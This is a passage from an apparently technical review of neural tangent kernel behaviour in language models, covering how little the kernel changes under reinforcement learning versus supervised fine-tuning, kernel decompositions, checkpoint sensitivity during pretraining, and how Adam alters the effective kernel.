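Unlike the kernel distance, this measure responds to scale, and it exaggerates changes in entries that started near zero. Neither property undermines the reinforcement learning result, because the changes there were small even on this more sensitive measure. But comparing two endpoints can't show whether the kernel changed early or late in the run, and Nguyen and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

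They also tested whether the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights reproduces the fine-tuned model's predictions. They used public models and measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The table gives their results.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence from the linearized model | Weights left unchanged |
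|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | supervised | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | reinforcement | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | reinforcement | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | reinforcement | 0.042 | 79.9% |
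| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | reinforcement | 0.052 | 79.3% |

A divergence of 0.05 means that, on a geometric average, the fine-tuned model gives its own next words about 5% more probability than the linearized model does. At 12.73, it gives them about 340,000 times as much, so the linearized model is useless as an approximation.

The two models that started from Qwen3-8B-Base are the closest to a matched pair. Their divergences differ by a factor of more than 400, but different groups trained them on different data for different lengths of time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning also leaves more weights unchanged, but the supervised Klear model left more of them unchanged than two of the reinforcement-learning models did. The number of weights that move therefore doesn't determine whether the linear model works.

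If reinforcement learning hardly changed the starting model's predictions, the divergence could be small partly because the fine-tuned models inherited those predictions, as in Loo and colleagues' late switches. Ruling this out would require the divergence between each fine-tuned model and its starting model, which the comparison doesn't include.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how far the hidden activations drifted. They took the leading directions of each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning and averaged the angles between the two sets. The angles were consistently small after reinforcement learning and substantially larger after supervised fine-tuning, matching the kernel results in this study.

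The learning rate partly explains the result. Nguyen and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.000001 for reinforcement learning. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 512 steps could move a weight by about 0.0005, while typical weights are a few hundredths. They don't give the settings of the supervised run, so larger steps may account for some of its larger kernel change.

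### What the lazy regime costs, and when it ends

If the kernel hardly moves, a model should quickly learn only tasks that suit its starting kernel. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They pretrained a network on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct label. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the kernel at the start of reinforcement learning aligned with the labels of the rare digits, and the longer the network took to learn them. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' account of grokking, in which a poorly aligned initial kernel delays generalization.

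Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained separately on easy and hard mathematics problems. Accuracy rose mostly on the easy ones. But after 512 steps on the hard problems alone, the model solved 69.9% of the problems in the OlympiadBench test set at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 68.8% before training and 66.4% after training on the easy problems. The gain of about one point from training on hard problems comes from a single run and may be noise.

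When the hard-problem run was extended to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down. The model solved more and more problems that it had never solved before, while forgetting easier ones. Laziness during reinforcement learning therefore depends on the length of the run as well as the method, and a kernel that looks frozen at 512 steps may change with more training.

Tomihari looks at which parts of the kernel do the work. The score of each possible next word is the product of a vector of weights for that word and the last hidden activations $\phi$. (The matrix $W$ of these weights is the classifier, or unembedding.) The kernel therefore splits into two parts,

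$$K(x,x')=\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')\big)\,I+W\,\frac{\partial\phi(x)}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial\phi(x')}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}W^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix over the vocabulary and $\theta$ stands for all the weights before the classifier. The first part comes from training the classifier itself and the second from training everything before it.

In two models of about three billion weights, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the activations for unrelated samples pointed in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.61 and 0.66. The first part of the kernel therefore distinguishes poorly between contexts. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.6, rewarding a word in one context raises its score in the other by 60% as much. Tomihari proves that, when activations never have a negative inner product, the first part raises the score of the sampled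 word the most in every context. This helps explain why reinforcement learning tends to make models more confident and their answers less varied.

Learning that depends on context must come from the second part. Tomihari tracked how far each group of weights had moved from its starting point, as a share of its total movement, and found that the classifier finished moving first. Training the classifier first and then the whole model also sped up reinforcement learning. Since the second part contains $W$, an early change in the classifier would change the kernel early too. But the experiment tracked the weights, not the kernel, so it only suggests that the small kernel change under reinforcement learning happens near the start.

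### Supervised fine-tuning and its first tenth

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, assume that supervised fine-tuning is lazy, and the experiment that they ran to check a consequence of this gives a mixed picture. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on worked solutions to 500 mathematics problems, written by other models, and tracked the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|^2}{L},$$

where $L$ is the loss. In runs with three or more solutions per problem, $\rho$ rose to about ten times its initial value during the first tenth of training, then settled.

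By the chain rule, the squared gradient norm is $r^\top K\,r$, where $r$ is the vector of residuals and $K$ is the kernel. When the loss is half the squared error, the ratio $\rho$ is therefore twice the weighted average of eigenvalues that Nikolaou and colleagues track, before they divide by the trace. If the kernel is fixed and the steps are tiny, this average cannot rise, so a tenfold rise would require the kernel to change.

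Language models use a different loss, and Yu and colleagues trained on small batches, so the conclusion is less secure here. They offer two explanations. The kernel may adapt fastest at the start, before the lazy regime begins, or the gradients from different solutions may cancel by varying amounts. Their finding that $\rho$ was much more stable with a single solution per problem favours cancellation. If the kernel adapted quickly regardless of the data, $\rho$ should have spiked there too. They didn't measure the kernel. Measuring it at a few checkpoints in the first tenth of training would decide between the two explanations.

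This, together with the large kernel change that Nguyen and colleagues saw, makes it doubtful that supervised fine-tuning is lazy in general. Malladi and colleagues' result concerned prompt-based fine-tuning, while the recent failures of the linear model come from training on long chains of reasoning. Whether training is lazy probably depends more on how far the new data are from what the model already does than on whether the training counts as fine-tuning.

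### Pretraining: no velocity curve yet

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no measurements of kernel velocity across the checkpoints of a language model's pretraining. The amount of computation is one likely reason. A language model has one output for every entry in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. With 50,000 outputs, a full kernel on 500 positions in a text takes 25 million gradients, compared with 5,000 for 500 CIFAR-10 images. Keeping only the output for the correct next word would reduce this to 500 gradients, which is feasible for small models. Some of these, such as the Pythia family, have public checkpoints from throughout training.

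The closest kernel evidence comes from the small language models of Nikolaou and colleagues. The kernel's trace rose throughout training, while the remaining error moved to weaker directions of the kernel. This is evidence against the kernel freezing completely, but its shape could still be fixed while its overall size grows.

One reason the pattern from image classifiers may not hold in pretraining is that a language model usually sees most of its training text only once or a few times, so "the first few epochs" has no counterpart. Results from image classifiers have to be converted into steps, examples or shares of a run, and the prediction depends on which unit is used. The 800 to 1,200 steps of Fort and colleagues' fast phase would be about a fifth of a 5,000-step run but about a thousandth of a million-step run.

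The second is that a language model never fits its data. In image classifiers, the kernel settled at about the time the residuals became small. The next word in a text is often uncertain even for a perfect model, so the residuals stay large. If a text continues with "yes" or "no" equally often, the best a model can do is give each a probability of one half, which leaves a residual of 0.5 or −0.5 on every example. These residuals cancel on average but not within a small batch, so the kernel keeps fluctuating until the learning rate falls. The language model also still has error that training could remove. In Bordelon and colleagues' model, which trains on fresh data at every step, the kernel grows without limit when the task is hard. Language modelling is closer to that setting than to training on CIFAR-10 for a hundred epochs.

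### Features that emerge during pretraining

Some researchers track a model's interpretable features instead of its kernel. They fit a sparse dictionary, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. These directions often correspond to something a person can name.

Features are hard to match across checkpoints when each checkpoint has its own dictionary. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for several checkpoints, to track when linguistic features emerge and consolidate. Each feature has a direction vector in each checkpoint, and the relative length of these vectors shows where the feature is present. For two checkpoints, this gives a score from 0, for a feature found only in the earlier one, to 1, for a feature found only in the later one. A feature whose vector has length 3 in the earlier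 checkpoint and 1 in the later one scores 0.25. The method also measures how much a feature contributes to the model's preference for correct text over incorrect text.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies sparse dictionaries to the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M. A dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint reproduced the final matrix but failed on early ones. Dictionaries with 8,192 or 24,576 features, fitted across checkpoints, reproduced both early and late matrices. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint also worked but needed many more features active at once.

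The unembedding matrix therefore changed substantially during pretraining. It appears in the second part of the kernel in Tomihari's decomposition, so the kernel may also have changed, though not necessarily. If the hidden activations and the unembedding matrix rotate together, the model's predictions and its kernel stay the same, but a dictionary fitted after the rotation fails on the weights from before it. Conversely, a crosscoder could find the same features at two checkpoints even if changes in the earlier layers had altered how strongly a training step affects those features. Dictionary studies can therefore show when a concept appears, but not whether the tangent features have frozen.

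### When is pretraining sensitive to tiny changes?

In image classifiers, sensitivity to a tiny change in the weights drops sharply within the first few percent of training. Liu, Xie and colleagues ran a related test on a language model with 76.8 million weights (*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, November 2026). They took two copies of the model at a checkpoint, changed the weights of one by about one part in 100,000, trained both on identical batches, and measured how far the copies separated.

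In a 5,000-step run, a change at step 2,000 made the two copies' updates almost unrelated after 200 steps, with a relative distance of 0.96. The copies then had nearly equal losses but disagreed on the most likely next word in 35.7% of cases. A change at step 4,000 gave a distance of only 0.04. After 1,000 further steps, copies from the step-2,000 checkpoint disagreed on about 27% of next words, compared with 1% to 1.5% for copies from the step-4,000 checkpoint.

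So the language model was still very sensitive 40% of the way through its run. In two more runs with different random seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints came at steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the stable ones at step 5,000. If this sensitivity marked the end of the fast kernel phase, as it seemed to in VGG-16, that phase would take up the first 30% to 70% of the run.

The learning rate is a simpler explanation. Across ten checkpoints, its correlation with the final separation of the copies was 0.984, compared with 0.640 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed for the purpose. Smaller steps late in training would make the copies diverge more slowly even if the model's features were still changing. After Liu and colleagues controlled for learning rate and update size, the score was still somewhat associated with the growth of the difference between the copies, but the evidence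 is weak (p = 0.057 from ten checkpoints). A run at 0.8 times the learning rate also had sensitive and stable checkpoints, but its learning rate followed the same schedule. A run at a constant learning rate, like the one Fort and colleagues used for ResNet-20, would be a better test.

Liu and colleagues found a weaker effect in OLMo-1B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The copies disagreed on about 2.3% of next words, and their generated texts were identical 64% of the time after 1,000 steps. The 2,000 steps of training began from an existing checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't cover the start of pretraining.

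### Adam changes which kernel matters

Liu and colleagues also tried altering Adam's running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient instead of the weights. Altering either average separated the copies about as much as altering the weights did, with mean distances of 0.51 and 0.53 compared with 0.51.

The kernel equation $df/dt=-K\,r$ assumes plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{v_j}$, where $v_j$ is the running average of that weight's squared gradient. Leaving momentum aside, the predictions therefore follow a different kernel,

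$$K_v(x,x')=\sum_j\frac{1}{\sqrt{v_j}}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_j}.$$

For the network $abx$ at $a=1$, $b=2$, the derivatives at $x=1$ are 2 with respect to $a$ and 1 with respect to $b$. If $\sqrt{v_j}$ is 1 for both weights, the coefficient of $xx'$ in $K_v$ is 5, as in plain gradient descent. If $\sqrt{v_j}$ is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, the coefficient is 3, although the weights are the same. In a larger network, the shape of $K_v$ can change as well as its scale. A language model's tangent features could therefore freeze, leaving the ordinary empirical NTK constant, while Adam's averages continued to change how the model learns.

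However, Adam alone doesn't remove the early slowdown. Fort and colleagues also saw it with Adam, and the vision transformer was trained with AdamW, a close variant.
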